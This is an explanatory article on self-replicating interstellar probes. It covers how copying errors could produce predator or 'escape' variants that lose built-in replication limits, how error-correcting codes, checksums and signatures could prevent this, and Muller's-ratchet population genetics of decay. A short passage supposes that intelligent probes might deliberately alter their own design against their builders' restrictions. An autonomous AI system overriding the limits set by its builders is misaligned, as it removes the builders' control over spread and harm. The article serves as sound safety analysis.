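The encounter terms also don't include distance. With these numbers the originals decline when there are more than 1.98 predators, so if x and y count single probes, two predators would be enough to make a population spread over the whole galaxy shrink. Chen and colleagues were interested only in the general behaviour and did not claim that their values were realistic. But a model in which every probe can meet every other is a poor guide to whether predators would win or how fast.

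### Why Chen and colleagues advise against a kill code

A builder might want each new probe to compare itself with the original design and shut down if it had changed too much to count as the same kind of machine. Cells similarly destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged beyond repair. Chen and colleagues recommend against such a shutdown, at least if it works by stopping the probe from gathering material.

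Their reason is that such a kill code makes recognising kin and gathering material depend on each other, so a single error is more likely to disturb both. The error might produce a probe that can neither recognise its relatives nor mine, and so lives entirely off other probes. That brings back the case A = 0, in which predators and prey hold each other in check. The population then cycles or settles at a fixed size, and exponential growth stops. If the two systems are separate, a probe that can't recognise its kin can probably still mine, and its descendants will replace the originals and keep spreading.

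Chen and colleagues count this as a success because they assume the probes are meant to spread. A builder who shared Sagan and Newman's fears would want the opposite. For that builder, a predator that can live only on other probes would be a much less serious accident than one that can live on anything, and a kill code that usually worked would be worth having even if it sometimes failed in this way.

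### Catching an expanding front

Wiley objects that predators could not catch most of their prey. He assumes that probes can meet only inside a star system, since a craft travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light is hard to intercept. The original probes travel outward as fast as they can, stop to copy themselves, and send the copies farther out. Predators have to make the same stops, so they don't gain on the original probes. A predator that copied itself less often might overtake the probes ahead of it, but only in one direction, while probes elsewhere kept moving outward.

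If predators arise to the east of the home star, the probes heading west will reach the far edge of the galaxy first. But the predators can stop the original probes from getting past them, leaving an unvisited region behind them that Wiley calls a predator shadow. Enough predators arising all around the home star could fence the expansion in completely, but this would take many separate mutations, and probes from other civilisations might still fill the gaps.

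This argument is a good reply to Chyba and Hand, and it also counts against the rapid extinction in Chen and colleagues' model. However, if Chen and colleagues are right that mutants could still mine, the shadow would not stay empty, because the mutants could settle it themselves.

Wiley's argument also depends on the mutants being no faster than the originals. Suppose the originals occupy a growing disc, and a mutant at its edge starts a second disc. If both discs grow at the same speed, the second never gets outside the first. But if the mutants' disc starts 1,000 light-years from home and grows 10% faster, it will completely cover the originals' disc by the time the originals' disc reaches a radius of 21,000 light-years. This assumes that the mutants can find material in systems that other probes have already used.

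Mutants could gain the extra speed by losing a limit. In Kowald's starting figures, each hop takes 1,000 years, including copying. If 90 of those years were a compulsory survey of the new system, an error that deleted the survey would make the mutants' front almost 10% faster without requiring them to attack anyone.

### Why a rare error could decide the outcome

The general argument for runaway growth rests on the difference between lineages that shrink and lineages that grow, so it doesn't depend on predators. Suppose errors strike a million probes. In all but one, the error cuts the average number of working copies each probe makes to 0.5 per generation. In the remaining probe, it disables a limit and raises that number to 2. After twenty generations, about one damaged probe is left, while the probe that escaped its limit has about a million descendants. Harmful errors could therefore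 be a million times as common as escapes without preventing runaway growth.

Mildly damaged lineages are less likely to die out. In the growing population described earlier, each probe leaves 1.33 working descendants on average. An error that lowers fitness by 2% reduces this to 1.31, so the damaged lineage keeps growing. It would take 15 such errors to bring the average below one. During an expansion, an escape variant may therefore have to outgrow a large population of slightly damaged probes that are also multiplying.

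The argument also requires that a few errors be enough for a probe to escape. Losing a restriction is generally easier than gaining an ability, and one wrong digit could turn a limit of ten copies into a limit of 90. Chen and colleagues' predator is an example, because it can already mine and has only lost the rule against mining its own kind, though taking apart a working probe might require tools that a rock-crusher lacks. If an escape needs several errors, the earlier ones must do little harm, or selection will tend to remove them before the last one occurs. How likely an escape is depends on how the builders store and check each limit.

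An escape variant must also be able to copy itself. In von Neumann's scheme this is plausible if the limit belongs to the extra equipment. A cautious builder could tie the limit to the copier, so that an error in the limit would usually ruin the copier. Following Chen and colleagues' advice to keep kin recognition apart from foraging would remove one safeguard of this kind. Even a working escape variant gains nothing if its extra copies have nowhere to go. A probe that builds 90 daughters in a region where every star is already taken may leave no more working descendants than one that builds 10.

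Finally, a new variant begins as a single probe, which could be destroyed by hitting a grain of dust. The predator models skip this stage. Forgan's predators are present from the start, and Chen and colleagues begin their example with 300. They chose the conversion rate B without deriving it from any error rate, and their value amounts to about one new predator for every hundred new probes. They note that the originals still die out if B is zero and the mutation happens only once, but in their equations a population can't die out by chance.

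The standard way to include luck is a branching model, in which each probe independently leaves a random number of working descendants. Suppose the region is full, so that ordinary probes leave one each on average, and the variant leaves 1 + s. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the chance p that the variant's line lasts indefinitely satisfies

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

For a small advantage s, the solution is close to p = 2s, so a variant with a 2% advantage has about a 4% chance of lasting and otherwise dies out by chance. This approximation fails for large advantages. A variant that leaves two descendants on average, where others leave one, has about an 80% chance of lasting.

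New variants are more likely to survive in a region that is still filling up. In the earlier example, with four daughters and a two-thirds failure rate, any one probe's line has a 57% chance of lasting even if it has no advantage. Early losses offer little protection if the same escape keeps happening. In the full region, a variant with a 2% advantage has about a 63% chance of establishing itself at least once if it arises 25 times, and about 98% if it arises 100 times.

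## The view that copies can be kept exact

Escape variants and slowly failing lineages both begin when a probe uses a changed blueprint. Frank Tipler accepted in 1980 that blueprints might change. According to Wiley, he replied that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and could build restrictions into a probe so deeply that no altered copy would ever work. Wiley calls such a copy a still-birth and suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to cause one.

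Some of the 1982 letters to *Physics Today*, printed under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, questioned whether any machine could be so reliable. The physicist Gregory Benford wrote that no template guarantees a faithful copy. Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that infallible repair would take infinite energy.

Even if perfect copying is impossible, the builders only need errors to be rare enough that none is likely to get through in the roughly 100 billion copies needed to reach every star in the galaxy.

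### How redundancy repairs a changed bit

A computer stores a blueprint as a long string of bits, each either 0 or 1. The simplest safeguard divides the string into short groups and adds one bit to each, chosen to make the number of 1s in the group even. If a cosmic ray flips one bit, that number becomes odd, which reveals an error but doesn't show which bit changed.

Several overlapping groups can locate it. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), review codes of this kind for a self-replicating machine that would work on the Moon. One of the simplest, the Hamming code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Suppose the data are 1011 and the third bit flips, leaving 1001:

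| Check bit | Data bits in its group | 1s in the group before the flip | 1s after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | First, second, fourth | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | First, third, fourth | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | Second, third, fourth | 2 | 1 |

The last two groups now have odd counts, while the first is still even. Only the third data bit belongs to both odd groups and not to the even one, so the computer changes it back to 1.

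This method fails if two of the same seven bits flip. If the first and second data bits both flip, the last two groups again become odd and the first stays even. The computer then flips the third bit, which was correct, and leaves three wrong bits instead of two. A builder could instead use the code only to detect errors. It would then catch any one or two flips but could not correct them.

Stronger codes tolerate much more damage. Ellery and Eiben describe a spacecraft standard that includes a Reed-Solomon code, which adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data and can repair up to 16 damaged bytes anywhere in the resulting block. Suppose a blueprint has a billion bytes, and random damage hits one byte in a thousand between repairs. The chance that a copy has a block with more than 16 damaged bytes is then about 5 in 10¹⁹. The chance of this happening at least once in 100 billion copies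 is about one in 20 million.

That protection takes only 14% more storage. Engineers can also put one code inside another, and Ellery and Eiben note that the resources required then grow linearly while the error rate falls exponentially. So the infinite resources the Nadjs describe are needed only for an error rate of exactly zero.

### How a checksum stops a changed blueprint

The builders calculate a checksum, a number derived from the original blueprint, and store it in the first probe. Each probe passes the checksum on with the blueprint. Before building a daughter, the probe recalculates the checksum from the daughter's blueprint. If the result differs from the stored checksum, the construction machinery stays off.

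A crude checksum would be the sum of the digits. If 4719 were miscopied as 4119, the sum would fall from 21 to 15, revealing the error. But the digits of 7419 also add up to 21, so practical checksums depend on the order of the digits as well. With a good 32-bit checksum, a randomly damaged blueprint has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. If all 100 billion copies were damaged, about 23 would pass. With a 256-bit checksum, the expected number is about 10⁻⁶⁶.

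Correcting a damaged blueprint repairs it, so the lineage can continue. Rejecting a damaged copy prevents the damage from being inherited, but that copy is lost. This does little harm if the parent's blueprint is still sound, because the parent can make another copy. But if the parent's blueprint changed during the voyage, every copy of it will fail the check and that branch of the lineage will end.

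Rejection alone could therefore stop an expansion. If each bit of a billion-bit blueprint had a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on each voyage, only about 37% of probes would arrive with an unchanged blueprint. Rejecting the rest would cut the average number of working descendants in the earlier example of a growing population from 1.33 to 0.49. Probes would need correction for ordinary damage and rejection for the rare damage that correction couldn't fix.

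### Why the ratchet would stop

Muller's ratchet works only if some probes carry errors and still reproduce. If the checks correct or reject every error, none do, because a corrected probe has the original blueprint and a rejected one leaves no descendants. Every probe that reproduces is then in the least-loaded class, so losing any of them to an accident doesn't raise the average number of errors among the rest, and the class can disappear only if the whole population does.

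Selection is much less thorough, because a probe with a 2% handicap usually leaves almost as many descendants as a sound one. A checksum stops construction whether the change is harmful, neutral or beneficial. It would block a wrong digit that wastes fuel and a wrong digit that removes a limit, so the same check could prevent both decay and runaway. (It would not detect a worn lathe that makes bad parts from a perfect blueprint.)

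### Designs that cannot evolve

Freitas and Merkle propose preventing evolution through the machine's design. Von Neumann's machine can build almost anything, but a replicator that only has to copy itself does not need that ability. They argue that a simpler machine could reproduce without being able to evolve.

Freitas and Merkle also advise against von Neumann's preferred method, which was to list the construction steps. They would describe the finished parts instead. Changing an early step can transform the finished machine, while changing a late one may only adjust a detail, so a list of steps gives evolution both large and small variations to work with. They quote the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought mechanical replicators were so brittle compared with organisms that making one evolve would be a separate and difficult project.

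This advice is more useful against runaway replication than against decay. A description of finished parts can still contain a slightly wrong measurement, and mild faults of this kind are enough to drive the ratchet. Simple designs are also harder to use for interstellar probes, which must cope with whatever material they find at each star. Freitas and Merkle were writing mainly about tiny machines that engineers could supply with suitable parts.

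### Wiley's comparison with human cells

To show that 100 billion copies is a modest number, Wiley compared the probes with the cells of one human body, which divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, or 100,000 times the number of probe copies. Cells repair their DNA and often destroy themselves if the repair fails, and many people never get cancer. Wiley concluded that, even without help from engineering, the risk of a "cancer" among all the galaxy's probes should be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk.

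The calculation assumes that copying a probe is as risky as dividing a cell. If 40% of people get cancer, the risk is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per cell division, and 100 billion copies at that rate would have a total risk of about four in a million. But the number of cell divisions isn't evidence of how risky it is to copy a probe. If that risk were one in ten billion per copy, there would be about ten escapes across the galaxy on average.

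Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, call the comparison incorrect because a probe probably has complex software and many components that each correspond to a cell. By Wiley's figures, the probes lose their advantage if copying one creates as many chances for error as 100,000 cell divisions.

Cancer also usually requires several mutations in the same line of cells. A probe might escape its replication limit after only one error, if a single digit sets that limit. If that digit changed undetected once in a million copies, 100 billion copies would produce 100,000 escape variants. Even if escape required several errors, a probe lineage may have more time to accumulate them. Normal human cells can divide only about 50 times (Ellery 2022, *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*), whereas a line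 of probes crossing the galaxy in five-light-year hops would go through 20,000 rounds of copying.

Bodies can also survive local failures. The immune system kills some abnormal cells, surgeons remove tumours, and many tumours are benign, which Wiley cites in support of his view. A tumour that kills its host normally dies with it. But an escape variant at a remote star might meet no resistance, and its descendants could travel to other stars.

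Elephants have far more cells than people but don't get more cancer, so even among animals the number of divisions doesn't determine the risk. This undermines Wiley's estimate but supports his broader point that good defences can make up for a larger number of copies.

Despite their criticism, Nicholson and Forgan agree with Wiley that the danger of mutation would not deter every civilisation from building probes. This is a weaker claim than that copies can be exact, because it requires only one civilisation willing to take the risk. Their simulation doesn't test either claim, since it assumes that every new probe is a perfect copy.

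### How errors could get past the checks

A checksum will no longer reveal an error if a probe recalculates it from the damaged blueprint and gives its daughter the new number. The probe has to pass on the original number instead. A digital signature would be safer, because anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can make one. If the key stayed at home, no probe could sign an altered blueprint.

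The checker can itself break and start approving everything. This alone does limited harm, because daughters built from a sound blueprint will have working checkers. The harm is much greater if the blueprint's description of the checker also contains an error, because the daughter and its descendants then have no working checker and later errors go undetected. Something similar happens in cancer. Ellery notes that selection there favours cells that have lost their DNA repair.

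If each of these two failures has an independent one-in-a-million chance per copy, they would coincide once in a trillion copies. The chance of this happening anywhere in the galaxy is then about 10%. A second independent checker, just as reliable, would reduce that chance to about one in ten million.

Extra checkers can break too, but von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a reliable computer can be built from unreliable parts. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, an online essay about mistakes in human and artificial minds, describes the general result. If the error rate of each logic gate is below a certain threshold, error correction can bring the overall rate exponentially close to zero with a moderate amount of extra work. Such results assume that the gates' errors are not too strongly correlated, but checkers from the same faulty chip factory might all fail in the same way.

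The chance of an irreparable blueprint also rises steeply with the amount of damage between repairs. In the Reed-Solomon example, it rises from 5 in 10¹⁹ to about 1 in 160 if damage hits one byte in a hundred between repairs instead of one in a thousand. The computer can usually recognise a block that it can't repair, so most of these cases would produce a failed probe rather than an altered one. Frequent repairs during the voyage would limit the damage, but the computer would have to keep working for the whole crossing.

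Besides using error-correcting codes, Ellery and Eiben would make their lunar machines depend on salt from Earth and metals from a central depot on the Moon, so that people could stop replication by cutting off either supply. Ellery later pointed out that, of these safeguards, only error correction would suit an interstellar probe. He also considered a counter that limits the number of generations, modelled on the DNA end caps that shorten as cells divide, but found such counters vulnerable to the same kind of runaway as cancer. A counter that allowed 20,000 generations would also hardly limit the population, since 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion probes.

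By 2025, Ellery was saying that layered error correction and generation limits could prevent probes from evolving apart. In 2019, he and Eiben had written more cautiously that divergence in a growing population appeared inevitable, and that their codes might only slow evolution.

### Changes made on purpose

Exact copying does not stop a probe from deliberately changing its design. Wiley expects probes to be intelligent enough to recognise an abnormal daughter, but such a probe might also conclude that the original design needs improving. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* limits its claim about error-free AI to cases where the AI wants to avoid errors, and adds that it is often unclear what counts as an error.

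The builders could forbid all changes, but then no probe could correct a flaw in the original design. If they allowed approved updates, the blueprint would be only as stable as the approval process. Ellery and Eiben would fix the connection strengths in their lunar machines' neural networks so that the machines could not learn. They admit this creates a quandary, because the printed circuits vary slightly and each needs some adjustment before it works properly.

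Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), argue that digital error correction could preserve a detailed statement of goals without loss, and that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue those goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. The second claim is much harder to establish, because storing a goal exactly doesn't guarantee that a machine will keep interpreting it the same way in situations the people who wrote it never imagined.

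### What a measured error rate would have to show

Wiley cites ordinary computer memory as evidence that engineers can achieve such accuracy. Each bit is stored as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so the computer has to keep restoring it. He describes the rate of undetected, uncorrected errors as negligible but gives no measured figure. Because an undetected error leaves no record, a lack of reported errors is weak evidence that errors are rare. To measure the rate, testers would have to plant known errors or compare the copies with an independent reference.

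People who hold this view would need to know how often a copy contains a heritable error that passes every check and leaves the probe able to reproduce. Published error rates are often per bit, which can make copying look more reliable than it is. Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve one error in 10⁹ bits and that one in 10¹⁵ is desirable. For a billion-bit blueprint, the first rate means an average of one error per copy, and the second means one altered copy in a million.

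The second rate would easily prevent decay in the earlier example, where 15 errors of 2% each make a growing population shrink. Even if selection removed no errors, a lineage copied 20,000 times would collect fewer than 15 on average if errors occurred less than once in about 1,300 copies.

Preventing runaway is far more demanding, because a single escape could be enough. If one copy in a million were altered, 100 billion copies would include 100,000 altered ones. If one in a thousand of those had lost a limit, there would be about 100 escape variants. Undetected errors would have to occur in no more than one in ten billion copies to reduce the chance of even one escape variant to 1%.

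Showing directly, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one copy in 10 billion has an undetected error would take about 30 billion test copies with no such error. Engineers might manage that many copies of a computer file, but they could not send 30 billion test probes between the stars. They would instead have to measure the failure rates of separate parts under intense radiation and multiply them together. A fault shared by all the checkers could make the true rate much higher than the calculated one.

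## How fast the ratchet would turn among probes

How much damage undetected errors do depends on how quickly a population loses its best blueprints. Population geneticists model this loss with three quantities. N is the number of competing individuals, U is the average number of new harmful errors per copy, and s is the fraction by which each error reduces fitness. For probes, U includes only the errors that get past every check.

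The plausible range for U is very wide. At the higher of Ellery and Eiben's two error rates for space systems, a billion-bit blueprint would pick up one error per copy, and at the lower, one per million copies. If a tenth of those errors were mildly harmful, U would be 0.1 at the higher rate and 10⁻⁷ at the lower.

### The size of the least-loaded class

John Haigh worked out in 1978 how many individuals the least-loaded class would normally contain. *How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) describes his model. The population always has N members, and each generation completely replaces the last. Each new member has one parent, drawn at random with probability proportional to (1 − s)ᵏ, where k is the parent's number of errors. The new member inherits all k errors and acquires a random number of new ones, U on average. All errors are equally harmful,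 none reverses an earlier one, and members never exchange genes.

The new errors follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare independent events. Suppose the number of errors per member also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of θ. Selection favours parents with fewer errors, which lowers the average to θ(1 − s) and leaves the distribution Poisson. Copying then adds U. The population stops changing when the two effects balance:

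θ(1 − s) + U = θ, so θ = U/s

In a Poisson distribution with average θ, a share e^(−θ) of the members have no errors. The least-loaded class therefore has

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

members. After a click, the same formula applies to the new least-loaded class, once the population has settled down again.

The balance is exact only in an infinite population, where the class never disappears. Haigh used it to estimate how many individuals drift has to eliminate in a finite one. Here are three examples in which each error costs 1% of fitness (s = 0.01):

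| Competing probes (N) | New errors per copy (U) | Average errors per probe (U/s) | Least-loaded class (n₀) | n₀ × s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁶ | 0.1 | 10 | about 45 | 0.45 |
| 10⁶ | 0.01 | 1 | about 370,000 | 3,700 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.2 | 20 | about 200 | 2.1 |

The error rate matters far more than population size because it appears in the exponent. Among a million probes, cutting U from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the least-loaded class about 8,000 times as large. Raising U from 0.1 to 0.2 shrinks the class so much that it would take 22,000 times as many probes to restore its size.

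### Fast and slow clicking

When a million probes with U = 0.1 lose their least-loaded class, the next class has about 450 members. It no longer gains recruits from the class above, so it shrinks to about 73 members over the next 230 generations. From then on, luck largely determines how long it lasts. Haigh fitted a formula to his simulations for the average number of generations between clicks:

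4n₀ + 7 ln(U/s) + 2/s − 20

For this population it gives about 380 generations. (Haigh found the straight-line relation with n₀ for classes of between 1 and 25 members, so a class of 45 stretches it a little.)

The formula fails badly for large classes because it leaves out how strongly selection protects them. If a large class shrinks by chance, fewer good probes are built and the average fitness of the population falls. The surviving members of the class then have a bigger advantage over the average, so their numbers recover.

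Whether the class recovers in time depends on n₀ × s. Drift takes roughly n₀ generations to eliminate a class of n₀ members, while selection takes roughly 1/s generations to respond, or 100 if each error costs 1%. Neher and Shraiman (2012), in *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet*, found that the ratchet clicks often when the product is around 1 or less, before the population has settled down from the previous click. When the product is much larger than 1, clicks are rare and the average wait grows roughly as

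e^(α n₀ s)

where α falls from about 0.8 when U/s is 1 to about 0.3 when it is 30.

For the class of 370,000, the exponent is about 2,900. The average wait for a click is at least 10¹²⁰⁰ generations, so in practice the ratchet never clicks. For 10¹¹ probes with U = 0.2, Neher and Shraiman's full formula gives about 1,700 generations and Haigh's gives about 1,000. Neither formula is meant for exactly this case, but a click every one or two thousand generations is a reasonable estimate.

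Neher and Shraiman also showed that selection responds late when the best class shrinks. That class supplies fewer members to the next one, which then supplies fewer to the one after, so the shortage spreads through the population gradually. Until average fitness falls, selection favors the shrinking class no more strongly than before, and this delay speeds up the ratchet. In one of their simulated populations of 50 million, the best class averaged about 2,270 members. It stayed near that size for a long time, then vanished within a few hundred generations.

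Etheridge and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb based on a different combination of the same quantities:

γ = U / (s ln(NU))

Below about 0.5, clicks are exponentially rare. Between 0.5 and 1, the time between them is roughly proportional to n₀, as Haigh found. The three populations in the table have values of 0.87, 0.11 and 0.84, so this rule also predicts that only the second would be safe. The boundary moves upward when NU is very large, but 10¹¹ probes with U = 0.2 are still above it. *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime* (2023) examines this boundary in more detail and predicts a similar change from polynomial to exponential click rates.

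Nobody has found an exact formula for the click rate, and Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026) write in *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* that one seems out of reach. Their approximations again suggest that n₀ × s is the crucial quantity. They simulated 1,000 populations of 10,000 members with U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, which makes n₀ × s about 1.8. Within 2,000 generations, the ratchet had clicked at least once in 942 of the populations. If the chance of a click was the same in every generation, the average wait for a click was about 700 generations.

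Mathematicians can prove more about a simpler version of the ratchet, in which selection depends only on which of two individuals has fewer errors, not on how many fewer. *The tournament ratchet's clicktime process, and metastability in a Moran model* (Igelbrink, Smadi and Wakolbinger, 2025) proves that when clicks are rare and the population is large, the clicks follow a Poisson process, so the chance of a click doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. If the average wait is 1,000 generations, a population has about a 37% chance of getting through the next 1,000 without a click. Probes in separate regions of the galaxy could therefore start out identical and end up with quite different amounts of damage.

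Haigh's assumption that probes reproduce in step matters less than it appears to. A real parent might build daughters one at a time over centuries, but *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations* (2013) modeled replacing one individual at a time instead of the whole generation, and its results agreed closely with the standard model. His assumption that errors never help is more serious, because rare helpful errors can halt the ratchet (*Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, 2011). Errors that exactly reverse earlier ones would still be too rare to help much, even with 2,000 errors to undo in a billion-bit blueprint.

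Each click reduces the fitness of the best probes by only 1%. Over 20,000 generations, the population of a million probes with U = 0.1 would go through about 53 clicks, leaving its best members with 59% of the original fitness. The population of 10¹¹ probes with U = 0.2 would go through 10 to 20 clicks, leaving its best members with 82–90%.

### Why mild errors do the lasting damage

In Haigh's balance, the average fitness of the population is e^(−U), whatever the value of s. With U = 0.1, a population leaves about 10% fewer descendants than an error-free one, whether each error reduces fitness by 1% or is fatal. Mild errors do less harm to each probe, but selection removes them more slowly, so more probes carry them.

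If every error is fatal, the ratchet can't turn and the loss stays at 10%. If each error lowers fitness by 1%, only about 45 probes in a million are error-free, and drift can eliminate them.

The range of dangerous errors can be quite narrow. Suppose a million probes still have U = 0.1, but each error lowers fitness by 2%. The least-loaded class then has about 6,700 members, n₀ × s is 135, and the ratchet practically stops. If each error instead lowers fitness by 0.001%, selection has little effect and errors build up at a rate close to U, but even after 20,000 generations they reduce fitness by only about 2%. The most harmful errors lie between these two values. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review, likewise reports that fitness falls fastest at an intermediate strength of selection.

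The closest evidence for how many errors in a probe's blueprint would fall in that range comes from software. In 2014, Eric Schulte and colleagues reported randomly deleting, copying and swapping pieces of code in 22 programs. After more than 30% of the changes, the program still passed all its tests. Ordinary software therefore tolerates errors much better than the fragile designs that Freitas and Merkle recommend.

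This is limited evidence about probes. A pass-or-fail test does not show whether a change made a program slightly worse. A navigation program that wasted 1% more fuel might pass, so the changes that Schulte and colleagues counted as neutral could include the errors that drive the ratchet. Moving a whole instruction also differs from flipping a bit, and much of a probe's blueprint would describe furnaces and bearings, not software.

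### How many probes compete?

Haigh's N counts individuals that compete for the same places in the next generation. A probe cannot take the place of another one 50,000 light-years away, so a galaxy with 100 billion probes does not have N = 10¹¹.

If only ten nearby probes compete for each opening, selection has almost no effect on mild errors. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts*, a study of bacteria that live inside other organisms, gives the usual guideline, which depends on the number of competitors (N) multiplied by the fraction by which an error reduces replication success (s). When N × s is far below 1, drift determines a mutation's fate as if the mutation were harmless, and when it is far above 10, selection does. For ten probes and a 1% reduction, the product is 0.1. A standard formula for the fate of a single error then implies that errors become permanent about 90% as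 fast as they would without selection. At least 1,000 probes would have to compete for the product to reach 10.

In the extreme case, one founder arrives at each star, builds a few daughters and faces no rivals. Each daughter inherits all its parent's errors and adds U more on average, so after d copyings a probe carries an average of

Ud errors

and has a chance of e^(−Ud) of carrying none. Fitness differences no longer hold damage back unless an error is serious enough to stop the probe from reaching the next star or copying itself there.

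Biologists create similar conditions on purpose when they want mutations to build up. In an experiment described in *Competence in Streptococcus pneumoniae Is a Response to an Increasing Mutational Burden*, researchers grew 12 lineages of a bacterial strain that mutates unusually often, alongside 12 control lineages. Every 12 hours they picked one colony at random from each plate and spread it on a fresh one. A faster-growing colony had no better chance of being the founder than a slow one. (Selection could still act among the cells inside a colony, which has no counterpart at a star with a single probe.)

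If the founders are this isolated, N drops out of the problem, and the damage depends on U and the copying depth.

### Copying depth

Doubling takes 37 generations to produce 100 billion probes, but probes that build more daughters need fewer. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, considered a probe that builds m daughters, each of which builds m more, for G generations. If every probe explores one star, the total is

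1 + m + m² + … + mᴳ

If each probe makes ten daughters, 11 generations are enough to reach 100 billion stars. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial, summarises a scheme by Ellery in which probes colonise the galaxy in 24 generations over about a million years. To produce 100 billion probes in 24 generations, each probe would need to make an average of about 2.9 working daughters.

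A line that crosses the galaxy in five-light-year hops goes through 20,000 copyings instead. With one founder per star, U = 0.1 and a 1% cost per error, the results are very different:

| Scheme | Copying depth | Average errors per probe | Chance of no errors | Average fitness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten daughters per probe | 11 | 1.1 | 33% | 99% |
| Ellery's scheme | 24 | 2.4 | 9% | 98% |
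| Doubling | 37 | 3.7 | 2.5% | 96% |
| Five-light-year hops | 20,000 | 2,000 | practically zero | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

After 37 doublings, more than two billion probes would still have perfect blueprints. The number of competing probes hardly matters over so few generations. Even if a million probes competed in a single population, selection would raise the error-free share after 24 generations only from 9% to 12%. The ratchet would take hundreds of generations to click.

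The 2,000 errors in the last row of the table are hypothetical, since a lineage would fail long before it collected that many. In the earlier example, where each probe leaves an average of 1.33 working descendants, about 29 errors that each reduce this number by 1% bring it below one. At U = 0.1, that takes about 290 copyings, or 1,450 light-years of short hops. At U = 10⁻⁷, a probe would carry only 0.002 errors on average after 20,000 copyings.

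The schemes with few generations are based on counts of probes, with no check that enough stars are within reach. After 37 hops of five light-years, a probe can be at most 185 light-years from home. A sphere of that radius contains only about 200,000 stars at that spacing, so the doubling would have stopped long before the 37th hop. To cross the galaxy in 24 copyings, probes would have to travel about 4,200 light-years at a time. The editorial describes a flight of five light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes 50 years, but 24 such flights cover only 120 light-years. Its figure of a million years is still reasonable, because crossing 100,000 light-years at that speed takes a million years, however many stops there are.

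In Valdes and Freitas's plan, which accounts for distance explicitly, the first probe divides the territory into large shells and sends one daughter to each. The daughters subdivide their shares, so flights get shorter with each generation. The design sets the number of generations, and every probe in the last generation is the same number of copies removed from the first probe.

Fewer, longer flights reduce only copying errors. If cosmic rays damage the blueprint at a steady rate and the damage gets past the checks, the number of those errors depends on total flight time, which would be the same for 24 long hops as for 20,000 short ones at the same speed. Long hops would also keep each probe's machinery in space for tens of thousands of years at a time, and Marinko doubts that it would last that long. A designer who wanted a lineage with few generations would need to know whether most errors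 came from copying or from travel.

### Damage at an expanding front

Probes that spread by short hops would resemble a species moving into new territory. Most of the founders of each new area come from the few individuals nearest the edge, so a mutation that happens to be common there can spread over a large region even if it has no benefit. Biologists call this gene surfing. *A functional law of large numbers for a spatial model* (2026) credits Edmonds and colleagues with first describing it for neutral mutations.

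Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues (2013), in *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions*, studied expansions in which both harmful and beneficial mutations occur. Harmful mutations accumulated steadily at the front, a burden called expansion load. This happened on a two-dimensional surface as well as along a line. They suggest this may explain why populations that have recently expanded, including humans, appear to carry an excess of harmful mutations.

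The same thing could happen to probes. Suppose they spread outward in all directions, five light-years at a time, with one founder per star. After r hops, the front contains about 4πr² stars, and a share e^(−Ur) of the founders there are error-free. If U is 0.1, the number of error-free founders at the front rises to about 680 after 20 hops, then falls below one after about 120 hops, or 600 light-years. Error-free probes still exist behind the front, nearer home.

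When U is 0.1, a flawless probe that leaves 1.33 working descendants leaves about 1.2 flawless ones, so with unlimited room the flawless class would keep growing and the ratchet would not click. But at a distant front, each shell of stars has only slightly more places than the one before. Most founders can therefore have only about one successor in the next shell, because extra copies arrive at stars that are already taken.

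Félix Foutel-Rodier and Alison Etheridge combined the two processes in a model called the spatial Muller's ratchet. *Existence, uniqueness and moment bounds for a spatial model of Muller's ratchet* (2026) describes individuals that live at separate sites and accumulate mutations. Their birth and death rates depend on where they are, how many mutations they carry and how crowded the site is. Mathematicians are still working out when harmful mutations can surf. *Can deleterious mutations surf deterministic population waves?* (2026) studies this for very regular waves, in which chance plays little part. One founder per star is close to the opposite extreme, where chance matters most.

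Bacteria provide some direct evidence. *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions* reports an experiment in which ten lines of *E. coli* spread outward for 39 days, or about 1,650 generations. The strain mutates unusually often, and the researchers sequenced its genome to follow the mutations over time. Mutations accumulated at a nearly constant rate. By the end, growth had declined in all ten lines, as measured by the size a colony reached in three days.

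The colonies grew at almost the same rate for about the first 12 days, or 500 generations, and then their growth slowed. The researchers found signs that beneficial mutations had accumulated mainly early in the experiment, which could have hidden the effects of harmful ones for a time. A short test of probes could be misleading for the same reason, if a few early improvements offset damage that was already building up.

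All ten lines could still form colonies at the end, so the experiment shows a loss of fitness rather than a collapse. It also used bacteria with an unusually high mutation rate and covered less than a tenth of the 20,000 generations needed to cross a galaxy in short hops. Any population with a thin front and frequent mild errors would probably lose fitness too, but the speed of the loss does not carry over from this experiment.

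*Environmental heterogeneity can tip the population genetics of range expansions* presents calculations in which a patchier habitat turned adaptation into decline, even though the supply of harmful and beneficial mutations stayed the same. Stars without usable asteroids might affect probes similarly if they forced the expansion through a few lucky lineages. *Mutation load dynamics during environmentally-driven range shifts* reports simulations of species whose habitat moves, in which some populations died out before they had crossed the landscape.

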